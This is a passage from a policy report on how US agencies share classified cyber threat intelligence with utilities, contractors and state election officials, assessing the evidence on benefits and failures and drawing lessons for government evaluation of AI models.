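| ISACs | Operators in one sector, or state and local governments | Alerts and analysis from members and government | Usually not |
| State fusion centers | State and local police and other officials, with federal staff | Federal intelligence reports, combined with local information | For classified reports |
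| Defense Department's programme for contractors | Defence contractors | Threat reports, some over a classified network | For the classified network |
| Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) | Electricity companies | Warnings based on their own network data | Not for the unclassified warnings |
| NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Defence contractors and technology companies | Unclassified threat information and free security services | Usually not |
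| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Technology, security and infrastructure companies, with government agencies | Shared warnings and joint plans for responding to attacks | Usually not |

An ISAC collects reports from its members, removes details that would embarrass a victim, and sends the useful parts to the other members. Much of its information therefore comes from companies, so it would still have something to share if the government sent it nothing.

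Fusion centers are more closely tied to secret intelligence. States and cities own and run about 80 of them. DHS places intelligence officers in many of the centers and gives cleared staff access to a Secret-level computer network, so a state that wanted classified advice about AI-enabled threats would already have cleared people and an accredited room. But the staff specialize in crime, terrorism and emergencies, and would need help connecting a report about a terrorist group to a score on an AI test.

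CRISP comes closest to what an AI evaluator would want. A participating electricity company places a sensor at the edge of its network. The sensor records data about the traffic, such as which outside addresses connect to the company, and sends it to the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Cleared analysts there compare the data with classified intelligence about hostile hackers. If they find a match, the Electricity ISAC, which manages the programme, can warn the company without disclosing the intelligence.

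Outsiders usually get access to the intelligence itself, but under CRISP they send their data to people who already have it. An AI evaluator could similarly send a model's test answers to a cleared laboratory and get back a score. As with a tearline, the evaluator would have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. CRISP's method also works best when a secret list can be compared with a large amount of company data. Whether a terrorist group could follow a model's advice is harder to determine by this kind of matching.

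### What has changed since 2025

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects much of this sharing. It is in force as of early December 2026 but will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. The law is also called "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a framework under which the government can collect and distribute threat information, and companies can voluntarily share it with the government and each other.

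The act appeals to companies mainly because it offers legal protection. A company that shares signs of a cyberattack under the act has less reason to fear lawsuits, including antitrust suits, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the shared material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that sharing it does not waive legal privileges such as attorney–client confidentiality.

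The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 and extended it through January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A further extension ran to September 30, 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

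The dispute over renewing the information sharing law is mostly about online speech. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it. The House version of the bill contains the renewal and the Senate version does not (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January, after the law's current renewal deadline.

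If the 2015 law lapses again, companies would lose legal protection for what they share, but nobody would lose a clearance, because clearances rest on the executive orders and a separate statute. So far the damage seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel wants an updated law that covers AI-specific threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a copy. The draft Great American AI Act would renew and update the 2015 law, according to Bullock.

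Even an updated act might do little for AI risks other than cyber threats, because its protections apply to signs of a cyber threat. An AI company that discovered its model could help someone make a biological weapon might not be able to rely on those protections when warning a competitor.

Several channels have also lost money or legal protection since 2025. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, was receiving federal money when GAO interviewed its representatives in 2023. CISA cut about $10 million of that funding in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement in September. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the ISAC, moved to paid membership. Small towns and school districts, which can least afford to pay, had relied on the free service. CISA also issues fewer alerts than before, which Daniel attributes to smaller budgets and fewer staff.

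Also in March 2025, DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The council's legal framework let companies and officials discuss threats without the public notice and open meetings that federal law requires of most advisory committees. The change did not affect anyone's clearance, but it made company lawyers more cautious about joint meetings.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS with help from CAISI, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The centre could warn a water company about a new kind of AI-enabled attack. Under the plan, it would not judge whether a model is safe to release, and its members would still need federal sponsors to see classified intelligence.

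## Did secret information help the operators who received it?

A company that stops an attack after a classified warning might have stopped it anyway. The useful measure is how many more attacks the company catches with the information than without it. Federal agencies usually count easier things, such as how many warnings they sent or how many companies signed up. A 2011 Pentagon experiment is a rare exception.

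### The 2011 pilot with defence contractors

In May 2011 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks, began giving three internet carriers some of its classified signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious code. Route Fifty's *NSA looks to protect defense contractors from cyberattack* (2011) names the carriers as AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink. The carriers checked emails and other traffic bound for defence contractors against the signatures and filtered out the matches. The Pentagon called this the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot. Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) reported that 17 contractors took part, including the biggest US weapons makers. Only the carriers had to handle the secret signatures, and no federal agency had to monitor the contractors' networks.

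In August, about halfway through an initial 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn told an industry forum that intelligence was the "special sauce" in the contractors' defences. Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* that the pilot had already revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions.

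Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then studied the pilot for the Pentagon, which gave their report to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it. The Washington Post reported the main findings. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program*, citing the Post, reports that the pilot detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data that the companies did not already have. Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, a summary of the Post article, reports that the early signatures were "stale when deployed".

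Two in 52 is about 4%, but with so few incidents, a true share anywhere from about 1% to 13% could easily have produced that result by chance. The count also gives every incident the same weight. If one of the two involved a foreign spy service looking for aircraft designs, it may have mattered more than the other 50 combined. Intrusions that nobody detected are not in the count.

Lynn's figures and the study's can both be right, because Lynn counted blocked attempts, while the researchers examined which detections depended on the secrets. Suppose the carriers blocked 300 emails using NSA signatures, and the contractors' own filters would have caught 290 of them. Lynn could truthfully report hundreds of blocked attacks, although the secrets had prevented only ten. A signature could also be new to Pentagon officials but already familiar to Lockheed Martin's security staff. Lynn had a reason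 to choose the larger figure, since the Pentagon was considering whether to bring in more companies. The timing does not help Lynn's case, because the speech came in the pilot's early months, when the signatures were probably most out of date.

The study found that companies with less developed defences stood to gain the most. Two editors of the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* (2012) disagreed about how to interpret this. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, concluded that intelligence agencies are better than industry at following attackers but generally no better at blocking them. Alan Paller, research director at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, replied that the pilot had been "quite successful" for contractors that did not themselves sell security services. Paller said the big security providers had known some of the NSA's signatures but had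 not used them to block attacks on everyone else.

Paller did not publish the data behind this, and then accused the pilot's critics of wanting it to fail. But his point is plausible and fits the study. The two editors were largely describing different recipients, and an average over 17 contractors that included the country's most heavily defended companies would hide a large benefit to a poorly defended one.

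The NSA's more recent work with small contractors relies much less on secrets. Since 2023 it has offered them automated penetration tests from a private company, Horizon3.ai. The software tries to break into a contractor's network and reports the weaknesses it finds, such as unpatched servers, which the contractor can fix without a clearance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program*, the tests found 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors.

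Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters that most partnerships between government and industry added little to cybersecurity, but that this pilot gave "some additional measure of protection". DHS took over the relationship with the carriers in January 2012. By the end of the pilot, though, five of the 17 contractors and one carrier had withdrawn, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants*. A Pentagon spokesman said the contractors had moved the resources to other priorities. Four of the five were considering returning under an arrangement in which the government would send them signatures directly, so they would not have to pay a carrier to do the scanning. These four may therefore have objected more to the price or the middleman than to the information.

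The pilot did show that private carriers could handle secret NSA data safely, which matters for any plan to let a cleared private body hold classified test material for AI models. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for the programme that followed judged the pilot a success because it had shared threat information effectively with the carriers. Because that goal concerned only delivery, the pilot could have met it even if every signature was out of date.

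### What the later programmes measured

In February 2013 President Obama ordered DHS to extend the scheme, by then called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. DHS OIG's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) described slow progress. By May 2014, 40 infrastructure organisations were taking part, but from only three sectors: defence, energy and communications. Two carriers supplied the service, and DHS had added none since taking over from the Pentagon. Vetting a new carrier could take eight months.

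DHS sent the carriers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. An indicator is any technical trace that can reveal an attack, such as an internet address, a file or a signature. One carrier told the auditors that some indicators were redundant and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The auditors could not determine whether this complaint was fair because DHS had no way to check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the programme. So three years after the pilot began, DHS could not have repeated Carnegie Mellon's count.

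Some outside researchers viewed the classified programmes more favourably. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) interviewed 16 practitioners and experts for *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* and concluded that these programmes accept a small audience in exchange for "greatly improved information quality". They described the other information the government shares as "outdated or otherwise not actionable". Like the carrier's complaint, this evidence is a small set of opinions and does not replace a measurement.

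Classified indicators were a tiny part of what DHS shared. It sent non-federal organisations 673 of them in 2017 and nearly 2,000 in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). In the same years it sent private organisations about 332,000 and 408,000 unclassified indicators, or roughly 500 for every classified one in 2017 and 200 in 2018.

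The unclassified indicators are shared through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that DHS started in 2016 to pass them from computer to computer. Some were originally classified. For these, as with a tearline, an analyst removes the classified details, so the background that explains the indicator may stay secret. The NSA has also sent AIS unclassified indicators of its own since 2016, according to the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* (2018).

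When DHS auditors asked 17 participants about quality, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, including six of the seven private companies. Without that context, a hospital that receives a suspicious internet address has to guess whether to cut off a connection that its doctors may be using. Six of the 17 had to buy or find more information elsewhere, and five called the service effective or helpful. Some indicators were false alarms. The auditors blamed the quality problems on a shortage of contributors, late technical standards and too few staff. Classification probably contributed too, though the auditors did not list it.

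Participants also gave little back. Only 2 of 188 shared any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Two years later DHS OIG (2022) again found more volume and limited progress on quality. The figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) show how much the service came to depend on a few contributors:

| Year | Indicators shared | Non-federal participants |
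|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The 2022 collapse happened mainly because one federal contributor stopped sharing. The 2024 recovery came mainly from one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. The jump from one million to ten million indicators is therefore weak evidence that operators were safer. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private. The private participants they interviewed found AIS useful, but this group was unlikely to include companies that had given up on the service.

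None of these audits counted the intrusions that AIS stopped. GAO found a similar gap in 2016 when it examined the system that detects and blocks intrusions at federal civilian agencies. DHS had no measure of the system's accuracy or effectiveness and so was "unable to describe the value provided".

CRISP, which checks electricity companies' network data against classified intelligence, has a better record. Ball told a House subcommittee that CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, in October 2022 (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025). Microsoft and CISA did not warn the public until May 2023, so utilities in the programme had about seven months' lead.

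That is evidence that access to government intelligence can help, but it has limits. Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before CRISP's first reports. Michael Ball runs the Electricity ISAC, which manages CRISP, and was asking Congress to fund the program's expansion to smaller utilities. The testimony gives no figures for how many companies found an intruder because of the early reports, or how many detections would have happened without CRISP, so there is no result to compare with the pilot's two in 52.

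The programme has also reached the strongest companies first. In 2016 it covered several dozen large utilities serving three-quarters of Americans, while more than a thousand smaller ones lacked the money or skills to join (Behr, 2016, *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*). Participants now serve more than 90% of US customers, and the Electricity ISAC passes CRISP's findings on to companies outside the programme. If the 2011 study was right about who gains most, the utilities still outside would benefit most from the information.

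### When officials made the secrets public

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration declassified intelligence far faster than usual. It published intelligence about the Russian troop build-up and plans to stage a pretext for war while several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade. It also released information about cyberattacks quickly. On February 15, attackers flooded Ukrainian banks and government websites with traffic, and three days later the White House publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. The US government had taken about eight months to blame Russia for the far more destructive NotPetya attack of June 2017. In March 2022, the White House warned that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks on the United States and urged infrastructure companies to strengthen their defences at once.

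The forecast of the invasion was correct, but it is harder to say whether the cyber warnings protected American operators. No major Russian attack on US infrastructure followed, perhaps because companies had prepared or because Russia never ordered one. The advice, such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login, was already public. The intelligence gave operators a reason to follow it that month. In terms of the earlier risk estimate, it helped show whether an attacker would try but added little about technique.

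Private companies supplied more of the technical detail. Hours before the invasion, the security firms ESET and Symantec, along with Microsoft, found new data-wiping software on computers in Ukraine.

The clearest successes are those in which a federal warning led an operator to an intruder it had missed. In November 2023 the FBI phoned the public utility in the small town of Littleton, Massachusetts, to say its network appeared to be compromised. The security company Dragos then found that Volt Typhoon had been inside for more than 300 days. A detection signature might not have helped, since the group mostly uses legitimate tools already installed on its victims' computers. In January 2024 Jen Easterly, CISA's director, told Congress that the agency was helping several infrastructure operators that Volt Typhoon had already compromised, according to Industrial Cyber's *Select Committee on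 CCP holds hearing on Chinese threat to American homeland*.

Publication also let state officials act. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, drew up questions about Volt Typhoon that regulators can ask power companies without a security clearance. The questions include whether a company has patched the flaws the group is known to exploit and whether it has searched its logs for signs of intrusion. Someone with access to the secret evidence had to discover the group's methods, but states could then check whether companies had responded.

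### Who found the intruders first

Three of the most serious recent espionage campaigns against the United States came to light in different ways:

| Campaign | Who detected it | What others had missed |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020: Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software | FireEye, a private security company, while investigating the theft of its own tools | Several federal departments were victims and did not know |
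| Volt Typhoon | CRISP reported it to utilities in October 2022, and Microsoft and CISA published their findings in May 2023 | The group had been active since mid-2021 |
| Salt Typhoon: Chinese spies entered nine US telecommunications companies | CISA staff first saw the hackers on federal networks, and tips from industry later helped investigators trace them | The hackers had gone undetected for years |

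Three cases are too few to rank government against industry, and the public record does not establish whether CRISP's analysts or Microsoft's saw Volt Typhoon first. Still, SolarWinds is evidence that classified intelligence does not give the government a complete picture. The US intelligence services had every reason to watch Russian spies, but a private company discovered the operation because the spies had stolen from it.

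Private companies' information is incomplete too. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence vendors and found almost no overlap between the two, or between either vendor and four large free feeds. Even for 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5% to 4.0%. The few shared indicators reached one vendor's customers about a month later than the other's.

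Biologists estimate fish populations by marking some fish, returning them to the lake, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to vendors' lists of indicators for a hacking group. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators and 30 are on both lists. If the lists were independent samples, the group would have about 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30, or some 33,000 indicators, and each vendor would see 3% of them. Real lists are not independent, because the vendors have different customers, whom the group may attack with different tools. That makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Some entries may also be mistakes. Even so, two companies that had both studied the same group had collected mostly different evidence.

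People without clearances or commercial data can also add new information. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a volunteer community that formed during the pandemic to share warnings about malicious websites. Existing detection services had already identified only 25.1% of the COVID-19 sites the volunteers listed, compared with 58.4% of their whole list. The volunteers therefore found a larger share of new sites in the subject they had set out to watch. This is a different measure from the pilot's two in 52, since a newly listed website may never have attacked anyone.

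An intelligence agency's count of the groups that want AI help with an attack would probably be incomplete in the same way. It would leave out people whom only an AI company had noticed, through suspicious questions to its model, and that company would not know about groups that used a competitor's model or no model. A government estimate of *N*, the number of groups with intent, is therefore better read as a minimum that could rise if companies reported what they had seen.

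## Where has the sharing of secret threat information failed?

Federal agencies have sometimes failed to get important threat information to people who could have used it. Auditors and Senate investigators have examined several of these cases, and classification explains only some of them. Other warnings came late for ordinary bureaucratic reasons, or went to people who could not interpret them or were not allowed to pass them on. An AI evaluator with a new clearance could still face these problems.

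### Too few cleared people, and names withheld

For its 2023 review of cyber threat sharing, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven non-federal bodies what helped and what got in the way. The non-federal bodies included the Electricity ISAC and the Multi-State ISAC. GAO then counted the problems that came up most often:

| Problem | Federal agencies naming it (of 14) | Non-federal bodies naming it (of 7) |
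|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Operators not volunteering information | 9 | 0 |
| Information too vague to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 21 named secrecy as a problem, and thirteen named money or staff. The agencies that hold the secrets complained about secrecy at least as often as the bodies waiting to receive them. The questions were open-ended and the group was small, so the counts give only a rough ranking.

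Transportation Department officials said that when certain agencies give classified briefings on cyber threats, only operators that employ someone with a clearance can take part. This favours large companies. One non-federal body told GAO that operators in its sector often have 10 to 15 employees and hardly any cybersecurity staff, so they may have nobody suitable to send.

More clearances might not have brought in those small operators. Customers of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services did not have to handle secrets, yet the number of infrastructure organisations taking part fell from 40 in 2014 to about 15 in October 2022, and CISA planned to close the programme.

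TSA described a different difficulty, which affects officials who can already read the intelligence. Rules on foreign intelligence protect the identities of Americans and American companies, so an agency may hide, or "mask", a US company's name in its reports. Other agencies can ask for the name under a set procedure, but TSA officials told GAO that they had difficulty getting the names of transport companies that hackers had targeted. They could therefore know that someone was attacking an American transport company but be unable to warn it. CAISI could face the same problem if a report described foreign hackers misusing an unnamed US developer's model.

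Secrecy rules also restrict some unclassified material. Officials from one industry council said American operators with a presence abroad could not always get reports marked "For Official Use Only", even when the reports were about their sector.

All 14 agencies acknowledged that at least one of the problems persisted in their sectors. In its 2023 plan for carrying out its cybersecurity strategy, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to consider, by June 2024, whether more operators needed clearances. GAO objected that the plan had no way to measure whether this or the other sharing initiatives worked. The Office of the National Cyber Director disagreed with GAO's recommendation to add such measures.

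### What state election officials heard in 2016

In June 2016 hackers working for the Russian government broke into Illinois's voter registration database and gained access to as many as 200,000 records. Russian hackers also scanned election-related networks in many other states for weaknesses. The fullest public account is the first volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), which still has many blacked-out passages. The committee saw no evidence that the hackers changed any votes, but it concluded that state election officials "were not sufficiently warned or prepared" for an attack by a hostile state.

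| Date | What federal officials told the states | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2016 | Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson urged election officials to improve their security, but said there was "no specific or credible threat" to the election system | The Illinois break-in |
| August 18, 2016 | The FBI sent technical staff a list of internet addresses linked to the Illinois attack | Any mention of Russia |
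| October 2016 | The FBI, DHS and the Multi-State ISAC sent more suspect addresses | Which addresses mattered most, since many had nothing to do with Russia |
| December 29, 2016 | DHS and the FBI published a report that tied Russia to the activity against state election systems | Direct notice to the election officials of the states concerned |
| June 21, 2017 | A DHS official told a Senate hearing that the owners of the affected systems in 21 states knew about it | Whether the states' election officials knew too |
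| September 2017 | DHS phoned the states' election officials one by one | Answers to many of their questions |

State technical staff could block the addresses they received in August and October. But their networks get suspicious traffic all day, and to the staff the alerts listed "a few more suspect IP addresses among the thousands". Very few of them told their state's election officials. After the June 2017 hearing, election officials who had heard nothing assumed their states were not among the 21, and some issued press releases saying so.

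Classification is partly to blame for these failures. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that intelligence officials were reluctant to share classified information with state and county officials who had no clearances. The Intercept (2017) reported that Connie Lawson, Indiana's secretary of state, testified in June 2017 that no secretary of state could receive classified threat information from the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 13549 had allowed federal agencies to sponsor state officials for clearances since 2010, so these officials lacked clearances because no agency had sponsored them.

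The most striking omission from Johnson's August 15 call with election officials was the Illinois incident, which was not secret. Illinois had taken its database offline on July 13 and told its legislature on July 19, and the FBI had contacted the state about a week later. Johnson told the committee that he did not recall knowing about Illinois at the time of the call. State election officials would have learned more about the incident by phoning Illinois than by listening to him.

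Federal officials also had political reasons to say little. Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, said they did not want to "do the Russians' work for them" by spreading panic about the voting system. On the August call, Johnson raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure, and several states suspected a federal takeover. DHS then put the idea on hold until January 2017. So the department was trying to convey urgency to people who distrusted it, without telling them the reason.

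By late August 2016, Michael Daniel, then White House cybersecurity coordinator, had personally concluded that the Russians had tried to get into systems in all 50 states. DHS publicly put the number at 21, but intelligence from 2018 supported Daniel's view. Election officials might have treated the list of addresses differently if they had heard his conclusion then.

Yet much of what the federal government knew came from the states. After the August alert, DHS and the Multi-State ISAC asked states to search their logs for the listed addresses. These searches and the ISAC's own network sensors identified 20 more states whose networks had made contact with at least one of the addresses. In one case, a state's department responsible for elections received the list six days after the FBI issued it, and sent it to its counties two days later. The alert was unclassified and incomplete, but it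 led someone there to find that a listed address had scanned their system. They then discovered a suspected intrusion and called the FBI.

### How much of the delay was due to secrecy?

On June 5, 2017, The Intercept published a top-secret NSA report on another part of the Russian operation. In August 2016, according to the report, Russian military intelligence targeted VR Systems, a Florida company whose software helps poll workers check in voters. Days before the election, the agency sent 122 local election officials malicious emails disguised as messages from VR Systems.

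In a common account of this episode, local officials first learned of the phishing campaign from the leak. The Intercept's *State Election Officials Didn’t Know About Russian Hacking Threat* (2018) supports this for North Carolina and Virginia, using emails the outlet obtained through public records requests. North Carolina's election board began investigating only after the leak. Virginia's election technology chief asked DHS whether the state needed to take any steps, and DHS replied that it was still assessing the intelligence.

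The account is wrong for parts of Florida. The Miami Herald's *Phishing trip* reports that officials in five counties said they had received the emails, and VR Systems had warned all its customers on November 1, 2016, a week before the election. Many supervisors credited that warning with stopping them from opening the attachment. In Clay County, a virus filter had already caught the message. The FBI had also held a call with Florida's county supervisors on September 30 about a "malicious act" in one jurisdiction. The supervisors learned from the leak that Russia was responsible and that the campaign extended across the country. Lisa Lewis, the supervisor in Volusia County, said it had never crossed her mind that the email was Russian.

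The Intercept stresses that election officials waited about seven months to learn of the attack. The classification of the NSA report can't explain most of that delay, because the NSA did not have the information until the spring of 2017. An anonymous former DHS official told The Intercept that the NSA informed DHS in early May. The report was so highly classified that DHS could not lawfully pass it to the election officials, so DHS asked the NSA for a version it could share. The former official said the NSA did not treat this request as a priority. The report leaked about a month after the NSA informed DHS.

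Official warnings did follow soon after the leak. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's timeline, DHS notified the 122 targets that same month, June 2017. The day after The Intercept's article, the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election offices, sent an alert that credited "credible news reports" for the information and explained how to search email logs for the attack. The leak gave the commission specific information it could share with everyone.

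The FBI probably bears more responsibility for the earlier months. The same former official said the bureau had refused to share what it knew about VR Systems, even with other federal agencies, because it was treating the matter as an open investigation. DHS learned of the FBI's September call with Florida officials about half an hour beforehand, from a state official. This is one person's account, from a department with a grievance against the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment. But the committee's timeline shows a similar delay. A county technology administrator reported a possible break-in to the FBI on October 4, 2016, and the bureau formally advised DHS of its investigation nearly 20 months later, on May 29, 2018, although both agencies employ people with clearances.

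The FBI was slow again in 2021, this time with a public warning. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Target US Election Officials with Invoice-Themed Phishing Campaign* (2022) warned that election officials in at least nine states had received emails designed to steal their passwords. The emails were sent in October 2021 or earlier, but the notice is dated March 29, 2022. An industry council told GAO that the information would have been more valuable near the time of the attack. The notice did reach officials before the November 2022 elections, and there is no public explanation for the delay of five months or more.

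In 2010, GAO found that removing classified or law enforcement information could delay warnings from the government's main cyber warning centre by days. DHS's wait for the NSA was longer, at about a month. But the longest delays, of a year or more, happened because DHS did not contact the right state officials and the FBI did not formally tell DHS what it was investigating.

### Access without expertise

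State fusion centers should have less of this trouble, since many have staff with security clearances and a secure network. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a two-year investigation into what the federal government had gained from them.

The investigators reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports that centers had produced over one year, according to Security Magazine. They concluded that the centers had not produced useful intelligence for federal counterterrorism work. Government Executive (2012), citing an advance copy of the findings, said the reports were "more often than not unrelated to terrorism" and sometimes repeated material that was already public. One report was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centers since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

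Poor training was a large part of the problem. DHS had posted its own employees to the centers to make sure that good local intelligence reached Washington. According to ASIS International's *Problems at Fusion Centers Tied to Poor Training* (2012), they had received at most five days of training in writing intelligence reports, and the investigators heard their work described as "a bunch of crap". Federal employees were therefore largely responsible for these failures, which matters for the argument that AI assessment belongs in Washington, because that argument depends on federal bodies using their information well.

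DHS called the investigation outdated and inaccurate. It also complained that the senators had looked only at what the centers sent to Washington and had ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee rejected the findings and, as Dansky (2012) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union, praised the centers for a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

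The complaint about scope is fair, since the reports that offices sent to Washington reveal little about how well a police department used a secret warning it received. The investigators also read only unclassified reports. But their evidence does show that putting people in an office with access to intelligence doesn't make them good analysts.

DHS had a related problem in 2017, when its staff began contacting states about election security. The staff could see the intelligence, but several states found that they knew little about elections. Officials in one state said their DHS contacts admitted to "just reading the spreadsheet" in front of them. Another state reported spending a great deal of time teaching outsiders how elections work. Relations improved once DHS staff learned more about elections and whom to call in each state. By early 2018, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's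 *Russian Targeting of Election Infrastructure During the 2016 Election* (2018), states largely credited the department with "tremendous progress".

A federal agency with secret intelligence but few AI specialists would start from a similar position if it tried to judge AI models. So would a state that hired a retired intelligence officer to judge them.

### Cleared people who could not act

A person can have a clearance and receive a good report in time, and still be unable to do anything with it. GAO came across this complaint in 2010, when it surveyed 56 representatives of five industries that depend heavily on computers, including banking and energy. Nearly all of them wanted timely threat information they could act on, and 27% said they were getting it to a great or moderate extent. The figures for secrets were lower still:

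| Service from the federal government | Expected it to a great or moderate extent | Received it to a great or moderate extent |
|---|---|---|
| Timely, actionable threat information | 98% | 27% |
| Actionable classified or sensitive information | 87% | 16% |
| Security clearances | 74% | 33% |

About twice as many respondents were satisfied with the supply of clearances as with the secret or sensitive information they received. Leaders of industry bodies picked the respondents, so the results do not represent American industry as a whole. Still, the gap suggests that many people who obtained a clearance got little information they could use.

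One industry official told GAO that access to classified information was not valuable at all because the recipient could not share it. The official preferred unclassified information that members could act on. Suppose a cleared security chief at a water company learns in a briefing that foreign hackers are getting into utilities through a particular remote-maintenance product. The chief is not allowed to tell the engineers who run the pumps. An order to replace the product that night, with no reason given, might seem arbitrary to them and might itself reveal the secret.

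Local officials in Florida had a similar but milder experience. Ion Sancho, then elections supervisor in Leon County, was on the September 2016 call in which the FBI gave a vague warning and asked for secrecy. Sancho later said that in elections "secrecy is a poison pill", because officials need the public to trust what they are doing.

The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended splitting the information between two kinds of recipient. DHS can usually remove the secrets from a list of suspect addresses and send it to technicians who have no clearances. Senior state officials with clearances can learn why the list matters and tell the technicians to prioritize it. The technicians then need to know only that their superiors consider it urgent.

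After the election, DHS moved quickly to give state election officials access to classified information. By late 2017 every state's chief election official had an interim Secret clearance or had attended a one-day read-in. By August 2018 DHS had cleared 92 officials, towards a goal of up to three per state. Amy Cohen, who led the association of state election directors, told the committee that a classified briefing in February 2018 had been "incredibly valuable", though it had not answered every question. The committee warned that newcomers to classified information are often disappointed. At the Secret level they are likely to see only a conclusion and a little context.

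Election security improved over the same period, but it is hard to say how much the clearances contributed. States also received $380 million from Congress and joined a new ISAC for elections. By October 2018, 35 states were using free DHS network scans, which do not require states to have secret information.

The two-part arrangement works when the technicians' task is unclassified, such as blocking an address. It would not always work for an AI company. A cleared manager might learn from a federal laboratory that one of a model's answers about a weapon is correct, although the published literature suggests otherwise. Telling the engineers to block that answer would confirm to them that it is correct. The company could block the whole subject instead, but then biologists and chemists with legitimate questions would lose access.

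### What a clearance would have changed

Lack of access to secrets did cause some of these failures. In others, the people concerned already had access, or the information had never been secret:

| Failure | Would clearing the recipient have solved it? |
|---|---|
| Operators could not attend classified briefings | Yes, if they had someone to send |
| State officials did not know in 2016 that Russia was behind the scans | Probably, but an unclassified sentence naming Russia would also have done so |
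| TSA could not identify the companies hackers had targeted | No, because TSA could already read the reports |
| Johnson's call with the states left out the Illinois break-in | No, because the break-in was not secret |
| The FBI took months to warn election officials about the 2021 phishing emails | No, because the notice was open to everyone |
| Fusion centers sent Washington poor reports | No, because the authors needed training |
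| An executive could not share a briefing with the engineers | No, because the executive already had a clearance |

Clearances would have helped state officials most in learning who was attacking and how seriously to take the threat. In the risk estimate described earlier, that information helps estimate how many groups intend to attack and how often they try. State officials were also short of technical information about their own systems, but they could find out much of that themselves.

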